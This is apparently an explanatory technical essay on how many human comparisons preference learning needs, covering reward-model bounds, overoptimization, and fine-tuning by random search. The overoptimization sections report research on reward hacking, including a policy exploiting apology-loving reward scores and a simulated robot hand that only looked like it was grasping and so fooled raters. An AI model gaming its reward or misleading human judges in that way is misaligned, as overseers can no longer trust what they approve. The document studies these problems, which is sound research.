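When most choices are close, the constant is about 2, according to large-sample statistics. With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, the typical error is 2 × √0.01 = 0.2 reward units, enough to predict that people will prefer one of two equally good responses 55% of the time. Halving that error takes 400,000 comparisons. With GPT-3's 12,288 features and as many comparisons as Meta used for Llama 2, the error would be about 0.19. None of these figures depends on the number of weights in the policy.

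A small error on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. If both responses in every pair had the same length, the comparisons would say nothing about how length affects the reward, and a policy that wrote longer responses could go badly wrong. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao therefore add a coverage condition. Let Σ be the average, over all comparisons, of zzᵀ, where z is the difference between the two responses' features. Let φ* be the average features of the best policy's responses, and v any fixed reference point. The condition is that

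‖Σ^(−1/2)·(φ* − v)‖ ≤ Λ

for some moderate number Λ. In words, the compared responses have to differ from one another in the same directions in which the best policy's responses differ from the reference point. The reward lost by the trained policy is then at most of order Λ·√(k/n), and in the worst case no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee is for a pessimistic method, which judges each policy by the lowest average reward still plausible given the comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a problem with only four responses in which simply maximizing the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 reward units on average, however many comparisons there are. This can happen when a response appears in very few comparisons and wins them by luck, so its estimated reward is far too high.

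The quality of the comparisons matters too. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters whose partial attention shrinks the reward gap they perceive. For small gaps, the information in an answer is proportional to the square of the attention, so four answers at half attention are worth about one at full attention. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) identifies two other factors, the margins between responses and how well the comparisons connect them. If people compared jokes only with jokes and recipes only with recipes, a reward model with no features common to both could not learn which group people liked better.

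Later work shows that fewer comparisons are enough when the reward depends on only s of the k features, even if no one knows which ones. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) show that the squared error from n comparisons then falls from order k/n to order (s/n)·log(k/s), and they prove a matching lower bound. Reaching this rate can require trying every possible set of s features, which is impractical, but a faster method comes close under some further assumptions.

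The other reduction comes from the KL penalty. Without it, getting within e of the best average reward takes order k/e² comparisons. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proved that getting within e of the best penalized reward takes only order k/e, up to logarithms, when e is small and the base model's responses cover the feature space well. The penalized objective has a rounded peak, so a small error in the reward moves the policy slightly off the peak and lowers the penalized reward by only about the square of that error. At e = 0.01, the factor multiplying k falls from 10,000 to 100, although a weaker penalty raises the number. According to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), later work reached the same rate with a fixed dataset that needs to cover only the best policy's responses.

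Zhao and colleagues assume that a computer can find the best policy for any reward function. This may take a lot of computation, but no human answers.

### Fitting the policy directly

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. A response's reward is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The comparisons have to determine the policy, so DPO can be used to test whether it matters if the unknown is the weights or the reward.

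Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that learning a reward model can take fewer comparisons than DPO. In their example, the model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only s of k features. With n comparisons, the squared error in the reward is of order (s log k)/n for a suitable reward model, but at least of order k/n for DPO once n is large. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the reward model needs roughly a hundredth as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants.

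DPO does worse because the policy is more complicated than the reward. The policy's probabilities for the first token must account for the value of everything that might follow. That value depends on the base model's probabilities as well as the reward, so the right policy can depend on all the features even when the reward depends on only a few.

Shi and colleagues also trained a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2 on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, and found that reward models learned the preferences from fewer of them than DPO did. They cite experiments by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. By the formula for sparse rewards, that sparsity would reduce the number of comparisons needed by a factor of roughly five to eight.

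The advantage shifts to DPO, even with unlimited data, if the reward model is too simple to represent what people want but the policy is not. Shi and colleagues confirmed this by freezing most of a reward model's layers so that it couldn't fit the preferences well.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. For each comparison, a person watched two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The policy had no pretraining, so backflips were not already likely before the feedback began.

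The robot practiced to raise its predicted reward while people compared clips of its latest attempts and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. To choose the clips, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the ones on which the three models' predictions differed most. This was a crude way to find informative pairs, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

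The 900 answers trained a reward model, which then scored all of the robot's practice. In another experiment, a policy learned to drive alongside other cars in the Atari game Enduro from 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or about 3,000 frames per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimate that learning a reward model reduced the feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as giving the algorithm the true reward. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the policy for Qbert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

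The 900 answers carried at most 900 bits. They only had to identify what counted as a good backflip, not specify every movement, because the robot could then practice in the simulator until it found movements that earned a high reward.

The comparisons had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the beginning, using simulated raters, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

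### Exploiting the reward model's errors

The policy in Pong scored well on the reward it was given. Any reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons overrates some outputs, and optimization makes those outputs more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which the policy exploited.

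Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage from overoptimization grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the "gold" scores of a reward model with 6 billion weights to decide the winner of each comparison. They trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized policies against the proxies using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and selects the one with the highest proxy score.

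Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, in nats. The gain in gold reward followed

- D·(α − β·D) for best-of-n sampling, and
- D·(α − β·log D) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. To see the shape of the first curve, take α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gain peaks at 1.25 when D = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. With 60,000 responses it is down to 1.16, even though the proxy's own score is still going up. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

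More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't help, but training on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion weights reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. If every weight in the policy had been a separate unknown for the comparisons to determine, the larger policy should have done much worse.

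The KL penalty gave no better trade-off in these experiments than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

A newer study relates the best amount of optimization to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each response's reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many normal draws is only a little better than the best of a few. With a KL divergence of at most K nats, the expected gain is therefore at most

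√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2M)})

standard deviations, even if every response that people compared is a possible answer to every prompt. When K isn't the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2. The KL budget should grow in proportion to log M, so if the two are equal, doubling the number of comparisons justifies moving the policy just one bit further from the base model.

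Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-weight reward model in place of people and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Across the range of comparisons tested, the peak gain on new prompts closely followed √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, but growth in proportion to M or √M fit far worse. The theory assumes that judging one response provides no information about another. The gains grew this slowly even though real reward models generalize from one response to others.

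Removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern persists across training methods and model sizes. Programmed rewards have the same weakness. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that answered questions about charts was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold while its accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

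People can also be wrong about what they are judging, which the experiments with gold reward models leave out. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, and raters approved because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré suggest modeling what raters believe they saw, so that training can attribute their approval to grasping. In their theory, even a perfect model of these beliefs can leave several reward functions that fit all the feedback, but only one remains if the raters' beliefs vary in enough different ways across what they see.

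### When each kind of bound applies

The bounds for searching over weights are relevant when people can judge only whole models. Suppose a company releases two versions of a model and learns only which one kept more subscribers. If it can't trace this result to particular outputs, it has little more than a comparison oracle for the weights. The same is true of anyone who tunes a model without access to its output probabilities or their gradients.

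In ordinary RLHF, people judge individual outputs and developers can calculate the rest, so the relevant bounds are those for learning a reward. These bounds hold only while the comparisons cover the policy's outputs. Training moves the policy toward outputs that nobody has compared, so developers need new comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises keeping some human judgments out of training to test the final system.

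The bounds also assume that the features are fixed before training. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT had 6 billion weights, and training could adjust the features as well as the coefficients that combine them. If people's answers had to determine all the weights, k/n would be above 4,000 even with 1.4 million comparisons, and the bound would guarantee nothing. The reward model still worked when trained on rankings for only about 33,000 prompts, which suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of the features it needed.

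## How large the search is after pretraining

Even an algorithm that receives only scores for whole models may not need scores in proportion to the number of weights. The bounds that grow with the dimension d are derived for functions that can bend equally sharply in every direction. Since 2023, several groups have fine-tuned models with billions of weights using a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of such scores, which is possible only if the functions they optimized were much easier than those.

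### Curvature and effective rank

The curvature of a function in some direction is the rate at which its slope changes along that direction. Take

f(x, y) = ½·(x² + 0.0001·y²),

which is lowest at (0, 0). Its curvature is 1 along x and 0.0001 along y, so an error of 0.14 in x raises f by as much as an error of 14 in y. An algorithm has to get x nearly right but can be careless about y.

The effective rank is the total curvature over all directions, divided by the largest curvature in any one direction. Here it is 1.0001. For a round bowl, where both curvatures are 1, it would be 2. Adding 10,000 more directions as flat as y to the original function would also bring it to about 2, even though the function would then have 10,002 variables. Effective rank is one way to measure a problem's effective dimension, the smaller number that can replace d in estimates of how much work a search takes.

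Random probing can take advantage of a low effective rank. At each step, the algorithm draws a random direction a, with each of its d components from a standard normal distribution. It scores two nearby points to find the slope s along a, then moves by −η·s·a, where η is the step size. Averaged over a, this move equals a step of ordinary gradient descent, −η·g, where g is the gradient of f. It lowers f by about η·|g|².

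Any single step also moves the point at random in all the other directions, and f rises wherever it curves upward. If L is the largest curvature and E the effective rank, this rise is on average at most

½·η²·L·(E + 2)·|g|².

Random movement along flat directions adds almost nothing to it. With the best step size, η = 1/(L(E + 2)), each step lowers f on average by at least |g|²/(2L(E + 2)), while a step of gradient descent lowers it by at least |g|²/(2L). Random probing therefore needs about E + 2 times as many steps, however many weights there are. If f curves equally in every direction, E equals the number of weights, d, and there is no saving.

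### Fine-tuning with two forward passes

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, used random probing to save memory, because backpropagation can take 12 times as much memory as running the model. Each step of their method, MeZO, works like this:

1. Draw a random direction and shift all the weights slightly along it.
2. Run the model on a small batch of labeled examples and record the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the right answers.
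3. Shift the weights the same distance in the opposite direction and record the loss on the same batch.
4. Use the difference to calculate the slope, and move the weights downhill along the random direction.

The MeZO experiments used OPT-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, and 1,000 training examples for each of 11 tasks. On seven tasks, MeZO came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning or did better. In classifying the sentiment of sentences, for instance, MeZO raised accuracy from 58.8% to 91.4%, compared with 92.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On its worst task, it was 14 points behind. MeZO took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning, but those steps required only 40,000 measurements of the loss, while measuring the slope along every axis once would have required 13 billion.

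The whole update also has a short description. Anyone with the original model can rebuild the trained one from a random seed and the 20,000 measured slopes, which take up 40 kilobytes at two bytes each.

MeZO worked only when the researchers wrote each task as a prompt. To classify a film review, for example, the model might complete "It was" with "great" or "terrible." A suitable prompt makes the task resemble the next-word prediction used in pretraining, so the search starts close to a solution.

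A loss is also more informative than a human verdict of right or wrong. Malladi and colleagues trained a smaller model, RoBERTa-large, on accuracy alone. It did slightly worse than when trained on the loss at two-way sentiment classification (92.7% against 93.3%) and much worse on a topic classification task (68.6% against 94.3%).

To explain MeZO's results, "Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes" proves that if the Hessian of the loss has an effective rank of at most r near the current weights, MeZO is slower than gradient descent by a factor of order r, regardless of the number of weights. The paper assumes that the effective rank is low, because measuring it in a large model would take too much computation. Evidence from smaller networks supports this assumption, since most of their curvatures are close to zero and only a few are large. In the paper's experiments, MeZO was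 not much faster when it trained a small adapter than when it trained all the weights, as the theorem predicts.

Malladi and colleagues also drew on earlier work about intrinsic dimension. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) restricted training to a low-dimensional space, in effect setting the weights to w₀ + Pv, where w₀ is the pretrained weights, P is a fixed matrix and v is a list of k numbers. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest k for which training only v works about as well as training every weight. Malladi and colleagues cite values below 200.

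A random search space that small can contain a good model only if good models form a very large set. In three dimensions, a random line through a point almost always meets a given plane but almost never meets another given line. Similarly, 200 random directions are likely to lead to a good model only if the good models fill all but about 200 of the dimensions. Intrinsic dimension does not measure how many scores it takes to find a good model. Even the 13-parameter update for math problems took 90,000 rewards.

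### How much randomness saves

Peng and colleagues found how many scores are necessary when the total curvature is limited. Let Δ be the height of the starting point above the function's lowest value, and let e be the slope at which a point counts as nearly level. Define

T = LΔ/e²,

which is roughly the number of steps gradient descent needs (and is the quantity N in the earlier bounds for functions with many valleys). Suppose the total upward curvature is at most L·E wherever f is below its starting value, and that ET is at most d. Then the best randomized algorithm needs on the order of ET exact scores. The best deterministic algorithm needs on the order of d·min{T, √(ET)}, up to a small logarithmic factor.

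For a billion weights, E = 100 and T = 1,000, the results are as follows, leaving out constants:

| Setting | Order of the bound | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on total curvature (Xia and Yuan's bound) | dT | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Limited curvature, deterministic algorithm | d·√(ET) | 316,000,000,000 |
| Limited curvature, randomized algorithm | ET | 100,000 |

The constant for randomized algorithms is moderate. Peng and colleagues give a version of random probing that accepts a step only if it lowers f. It needs at most 12ET + 26T + 3 scores, or about 1.2 million here.

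A deterministic algorithm needs so many scores because the resisting oracle described earlier can make it use about d/2 of them on each useful direction. Low total curvature limits only how many useful directions the algorithm has to find. Suppose it has found k mutually perpendicular ones, each with a slope of at least e. Moving to the lowest point along a direction with curvature h lowers f by about e²/(2h). The k curvatures add up to at most LE, so they average at most LE/k, and the k moves together lower f by at least k²e²/(2LE). Since f cannot fall by more than Δ, k is at most √(2ET).

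Randomized algorithms need at least on the order of ET scores, even when they are given a lot of information about f. In the proof, f is a bowl whose center lies in a subspace of about ET dimensions. The algorithm is given this subspace but still needs about one score per dimension to find the center.

Random probing also needed far fewer scores than deterministic methods in simulations. In a problem with 100,000 dimensions, E = 4 and T = 8, it reached the target after 38 scores. A deterministic method that reuses directions it has already found needed 200,009, and one that measures the slope along every axis needed 600,001.

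Peng and colleagues also estimated the effective rank of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, while MeZO was training it. Their estimate was below 15,000, which supports Malladi and colleagues' assumption. But with T = 1,000, an effective rank of 15,000 would still give a bound on the order of 15 million scores, so low curvature may only partly explain why MeZO used just 40,000. The true effective rank could be well below 15,000, and T could be much smaller when training starts close to a good model.

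The theory is a limited guide to human feedback. It assumes that the scores are exact and that the algorithm is given E in advance. The search also ends at a nearly flat point, which may not correspond to a good model.

### Thirty random copies

Evolution strategies use many random directions per step. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the method to language models. Each step makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to all the weights of each. It scores every copy on the training problems, then moves the original weights toward the noise in the copies that scored above average and away from the noise in the others. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million weights at most.

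Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Accuracy for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best result from reinforcement learning was 32.5%. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found a much smaller difference in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, where they trained a newer Qwen model on the same puzzle and got 75.1% with 100 steps of evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1.

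A population of 30 is enough only after pretraining. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining a model with evolution strategies takes large populations, and concluded that methods with two scores per step are unsuitable for pretraining.

In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models require trying more random changes. They made 240 random changes to each of four Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and calculated the average improvement in score from the best of N changes. On all three tasks, the improvement leveled off at around 30 to 40 changes, and this number did not increase with model size.

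The leveling off is weak evidence by itself, because the best of many random draws always improves more slowly as draws are added. Liang and colleagues also measured each improvement on the same prompts they used to pick the winner, so some of the improvement could be luck. The more useful result is that a 14-fold increase in weights did not make improvements harder to find. Liang and colleagues infer that a few steep directions determine most of the progress, but did not measure the curvatures directly.

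Their explanation also accounts for why the reward often rose, peaked and then fell when they trained with a fixed step size and population. In a simple model with 16 steep directions and 112 nearly flat ones, the search quickly reaches the best values along the steep directions, while random errors along the flat ones accumulate until they noticeably lower the reward.

Hoy and colleagues measured this accumulation. If f were completely flat, evolution strategies would take a random walk, and after K steps the average squared distance from the starting weights would be

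α²·d·K/N,

where α is the step size and N the population. With their settings (α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps, 30 copies), the formula gives a distance of 86.6. The measured distance was 87.3. After training on three more tasks, the formula gives 173.2 and the measured distance was 173.0. GRPO had moved the weights by only 1.8. Nearly all the movement under evolution strategies was therefore random drift, and it grows with the number of weights even when the number of scores does not.

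The drift did little harm to the task in training, but moving the weights in a direction that hardly affects one task can strongly affect another. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Training on math with evolution strategies changed the model's answers to unrelated reading questions by a KL divergence of 0.23 nats, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. However, evolution strategies improved the model's score on an instruction-following test by 2.2 points, while GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

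*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that evolution strategies came close to GRPO on math and reasoning but made models lose earlier abilities. A low effective rank for the scored task reduces the number of scores needed, but it doesn't protect behavior that the scores leave out.

### Guessing weights at random

If improvements are common enough near the pretrained weights, an algorithm could find them without taking any steps. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of Qwen models of different sizes and measured the share of noisy copies that did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the share rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the model with 32 billion. On Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%.

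These shares overstate how common real improvements are. A change that only reshuffled which problems the model got right would match or beat the original about half the time, so part of the increase could mean that large models tolerate noise better. Greater tolerance doesn't easily explain why changes that raised accuracy by at least 5% also became more common as models grew.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method, RandOpt. It makes 5,000 random changes to the weights, scores each resulting model on 200 training examples and keeps the best 50, which then answer new questions by majority vote. These are the accuracies for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, where PPO is another standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

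| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| Putting a story in order | 54.7% | 49.0% | 56.3% | 64.5% | 56.5% |
| Classifying chemical reactions | 38.5% | 44.7% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 42.3% |

The comparison favors RandOpt, because it used 50 answers per question and the other methods used one. Voting improved the other methods too. The reinforcement learning results also depend heavily on tuning. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 10% on Countdown after Gan and Isola trained it with GRPO, while Qiu and colleagues had reached about 50% with the same algorithm and model.

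In a RandOpt run with 3,000 guesses, better formatting accounted for about 61% of the GSM8K answers newly scored as correct. RandOpt fixed the format of a correct answer on 19.0% of the test problems and turned a wrong answer into a right one on 12.3%.

Gan and Isola also tested 500 random changes on seven tasks and found that the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. The rankings of the changes on different tasks became less correlated as models grew. Noisy scores would also lower the correlations, but the finding fits the drop in performance on unrelated tasks when models are trained with evolution strategies. Someone who picks a model by its math score could easily pick one that is worse at chemistry.

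Guessing failed without pretraining and also failed on a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights. In a small experiment with curves instead of text, Gan and Isola found that the variety of the pretraining data also mattered. Near the weights of a network trained to continue many kinds of curve, there were networks that specialized in particular kinds. An untrained network had no good solutions nearby, and a network trained only on straight lines already predicted them so well that random changes could not help.

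### The same gains with frozen weights

Seven months later, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing the model's weights. They instead added a fixed random number to the score the model gives each possible next token, so one variant might slightly favor "therefore" and another "so." They then selected and voted as before.

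With 1,000 guesses, this method raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on competition math from 63.3% to 81.3%. Trying the same number of random weight changes raised it to 74.7%. With 5,000 guesses each, the two methods showed no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method did better in three of the other six.

Voting explains a large part of the gain for strong models. When Dufour and colleagues drew 50 ordinary answers from the unchanged OLMo model and took the most common one, accuracy on the same math test was 77.7%. Voting therefore achieved 80% of the improvement from 63.3% to 81.3% without using any scores.

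Selection mattered more for weaker models, though not always because it found better ones. On the chemistry task, it raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to 24.9%, while voting alone never got above 6.9%. The selected models reached 24.9% mostly by answering with the most common reaction type, which they did for 76% of the examples. Giving that answer for every example would have scored 31.9%.

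Dufour and colleagues do not rule out specialists near the pretrained weights, and they tested models only up to 7 billion weights. But their results make RandOpt's success poor evidence for such specialists. MeZO and evolution strategies are better evidence that the search after pretraining is small, because they produce a single improved model without voting.

### What each score would cost in human judgments

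Each query in these experiments scores a model on a whole set of examples. RandOpt's 5,000 guesses, with 200 examples each, required a million graded answers. In Gan and Isola's comparison, evolution strategies used about the same number, scoring 30 copies of the model at each of 167 steps.

The grading conveys very little information about what people want. The random changes exist before anyone scores them, so choosing one of 5,000 conveys at most log₂ 5,000, or 12.3 bits, which is at most one bit for every 81,000 graded answers. Choosing the best 50 conveys at most 400 bits.

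Programs graded the answers against a key for 200 problems, so grading took very little human effort. Many preferences have no answer key. If people had to grade a million answers, the 1,000 raters in the earlier example would need 50 hours each. A large company could afford that, but the grades would be too noisy for the purpose. When a model succeeds half the time, 200 pass-or-fail judgments measure its success rate with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If 5,000 equally good models were each graded on a separate sample of 200 judgments, the luckiest would score about 13 points above its true success rate.

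Reducing the standard error of each score to 0.1 points takes 250,000 judgments per model. At that precision, the 100,000 scores in the example with E = 100 and T = 1,000 would take 25 billion judgments, or 625 years of work for the same raters.

A low effective rank saves human effort when people have to judge whole altered models, but saves only computation when a reward model scores them.

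## Whether feedback selects existing behavior or builds new behavior

The search after pretraining is small partly because pretrained models already sometimes succeed at many of the tasks in these experiments. If feedback only makes existing behavior more frequent, the number of judgments needed depends on how often the base model already behaves well, and judgments alone can't produce anything it never does. A formula for the ideal result of RLHF supports this view. In practice, though, each round of training changes what the model tries next, which can lead it to behavior that nobody would have found by sampling from the base model.

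### The ideal result of KL-penalized training

For one prompt, let Q(y) be the base model's probability of output y, P(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. With the base model as the reference and the KL divergence in nats, the third step of RLHF maximizes

Σ P(y)·r(y) − τ·Σ P(y)·ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

To find the best P, define the distribution

P*(y) = Q(y)·exp(r(y)/τ)/Z,

where Z is the sum of Q(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ·ln(P*(y)/Q(y)) + τ·ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

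τ·ln Z − τ·KL(P‖P*).

Z doesn't depend on P, and the KL divergence is zero if P equals P* and positive otherwise, so P* is the best policy. In the earlier example, the clear, vague and rude replies have rewards of 1, 0 and −1. At τ = 0.5, the best policy changes their probabilities from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01.

An output with a base probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward, because the formula only multiplies Q(y). Language models give almost every sequence of tokens some positive probability, so in practice it matters how small that probability is. The formula multiplies the odds of one output against another by exp(g/τ), where g is the gap between their rewards. Suppose an output has a base probability of one in a million and a reward one unit above all the others. Its probability rises to 2.2% with τ = 0.1 and to 99.8% with τ = 0.05.

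A weak penalty therefore allows very rare behavior to become the norm. But the formula describes only the best policy, and training has to find which outputs have high rewards to reach it.

### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling applies feedback without training, by picking the highest-scoring of n outputs from the base model. This is pure selection, and its KL divergence from the base model has a simple formula.

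Let u be the share of the base model's outputs that are worse than a given output. If there are no ties, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) under this density. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

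For n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats, or about 4.6 bits. Ties make the divergence smaller. If half of the base model's outputs are perfect and the rest are useless, the best of 64 is almost certain to be perfect, but the divergence is only one bit.

Finding the best of 64 outputs takes 63 comparisons even if the judge never makes a mistake, because each comparison eliminates only one output. The final choice carries at most six bits of information. Choosing this way also can't make any output more than 64 times as likely as before, so behavior with a probability of one in a million stays below 64 in a million.

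### The cost of rare behavior

If the base model behaves well one time in a million, a judge has to see a million outputs on average to find a good one, and there is a 37% chance that the first million contain none. Yet singling out a one-in-a-million behavior takes only 20 bits by the counting bound.

The judge needs so many outputs because nearly every answer is predictable. When the answer is "bad" 999,999 times in a million, each answer provides about 0.00002 bits of information, and a million answers provide about 21 bits. The counting bound is much lower because it allows questions that split the possibilities in half. Someone who already knows what good behavior looks like can avoid judging so many outputs by writing an example of it, as OpenAI's contractors did in the first step of training InstructGPT.

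GRPO has a further problem when successes are rare. It generates a group of outputs for each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that if every output fails, every reward equals the average, so the prompt has no effect on the reward-driven part of the update. With a success rate of 1% and eight outputs per group, every output fails 92% of the time.

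*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained models to produce a particular quotation and rewarded only complete success. Qwen2-7B started with a success rate of about 3.5%, made little progress for 40 steps, and eventually learned the behavior. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The models also differ in size and training, so the starting rate may not be the only reason for the different results.

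### Rewarding one step at a time

Suppose the good behavior consists of three steps, each with a probability of 1% once the earlier steps are right. All three happen together only once in a million tries. But the first step alone turns up after about 100 tries, and the judge can reward it by itself. Once training has made that step reliable, the second takes about another 100 tries, and so does the third once the second is reliable. Finding all three this way takes about 300 tries.

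Each of the three steps takes 6.6 bits to single out, so the total is still 20 bits, but the judge's answers are now far less predictable. Each step would normally have to succeed many times during training. Even 100 successes per step would take only 30,000 tries, 3% of the number needed for the whole behavior to appear once.

Each stage selects only from what the current model already does, but the complete behavior becomes 100 times more likely than in the base model after the first stage and 10,000 times more likely after the second. Feedback can build new behavior through a series of these selections. This is probably how Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, since a person could prefer the clip that looked slightly more like a backflip long before the robot completed one.

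*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a general version of this result for a simplified language model with fixed features. If the base model assigns probability a to the right response, a form of policy gradient can reduce the chance of an error to e using a number of rewards proportional to 1/a + 1/e, ignoring logarithms and a factor for how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. If the base model does little better than chance, a can shrink exponentially with the length of the response, so the number of rewards can grow exponentially. If the judge checks the response after every token, the number grows only in proportion to the length. For a response of 30 tokens with two options each, random guessing takes about a billion attempts if the judge checks only the whole response, and about 60 if it checks every token.

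In simulations, responses that started with a probability near zero stayed there when only the final outcome earned a reward, but became more likely when every token was checked. But to check every token, someone must recognize a good first step, and a person can often tell whether the first line of a proof is correct but not whether it is useful.

### What coverage limits

A judge may not have to look at every output a model generates. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count judged and generated outputs separately. They measure coverage by the largest value of P*(y)/Q(y) over all outputs y, where P*(y) is the probability of y under the ideal policy and Q(y) is its probability under the base model. A large value means poor coverage.

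When coverage is poor, the search provably takes a lot of computation. Unless the judge scores at least an eighth of all possible responses, the algorithm must generate a number of responses at least on the order of the coverage value, up to a ceiling that depends on τ and the number of features. In the hard case, the base model rarely produces the only good response. An algorithm can either draw from the base model until that response appears or search through an enormous number of possible policies.

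The number of judgments can stay much smaller. As in the theory of reward learning, Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward are a weighted sum of differences in known features. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, works like this:

1. Draw pairs of responses from the base model.
2. For each pair, check whether earlier judgments already cover the ways in which the two responses' features differ. If they do, discard the pair without asking anyone.
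3. Otherwise, ask for both rewards.
4. Estimate the reward function, draw more responses while favoring those with high estimated rewards, and ask for judgments on these to improve the estimate.

The number of judgments grows with the square of the number of features but doesn't depend on coverage. If the good behavior has a probability of one in a million, the computer still has to generate around a million responses, but people judge only the informative ones. This works only if the features capture whatever makes the rare response good. Otherwise the algorithm could discard that response as too similar to one already judged.

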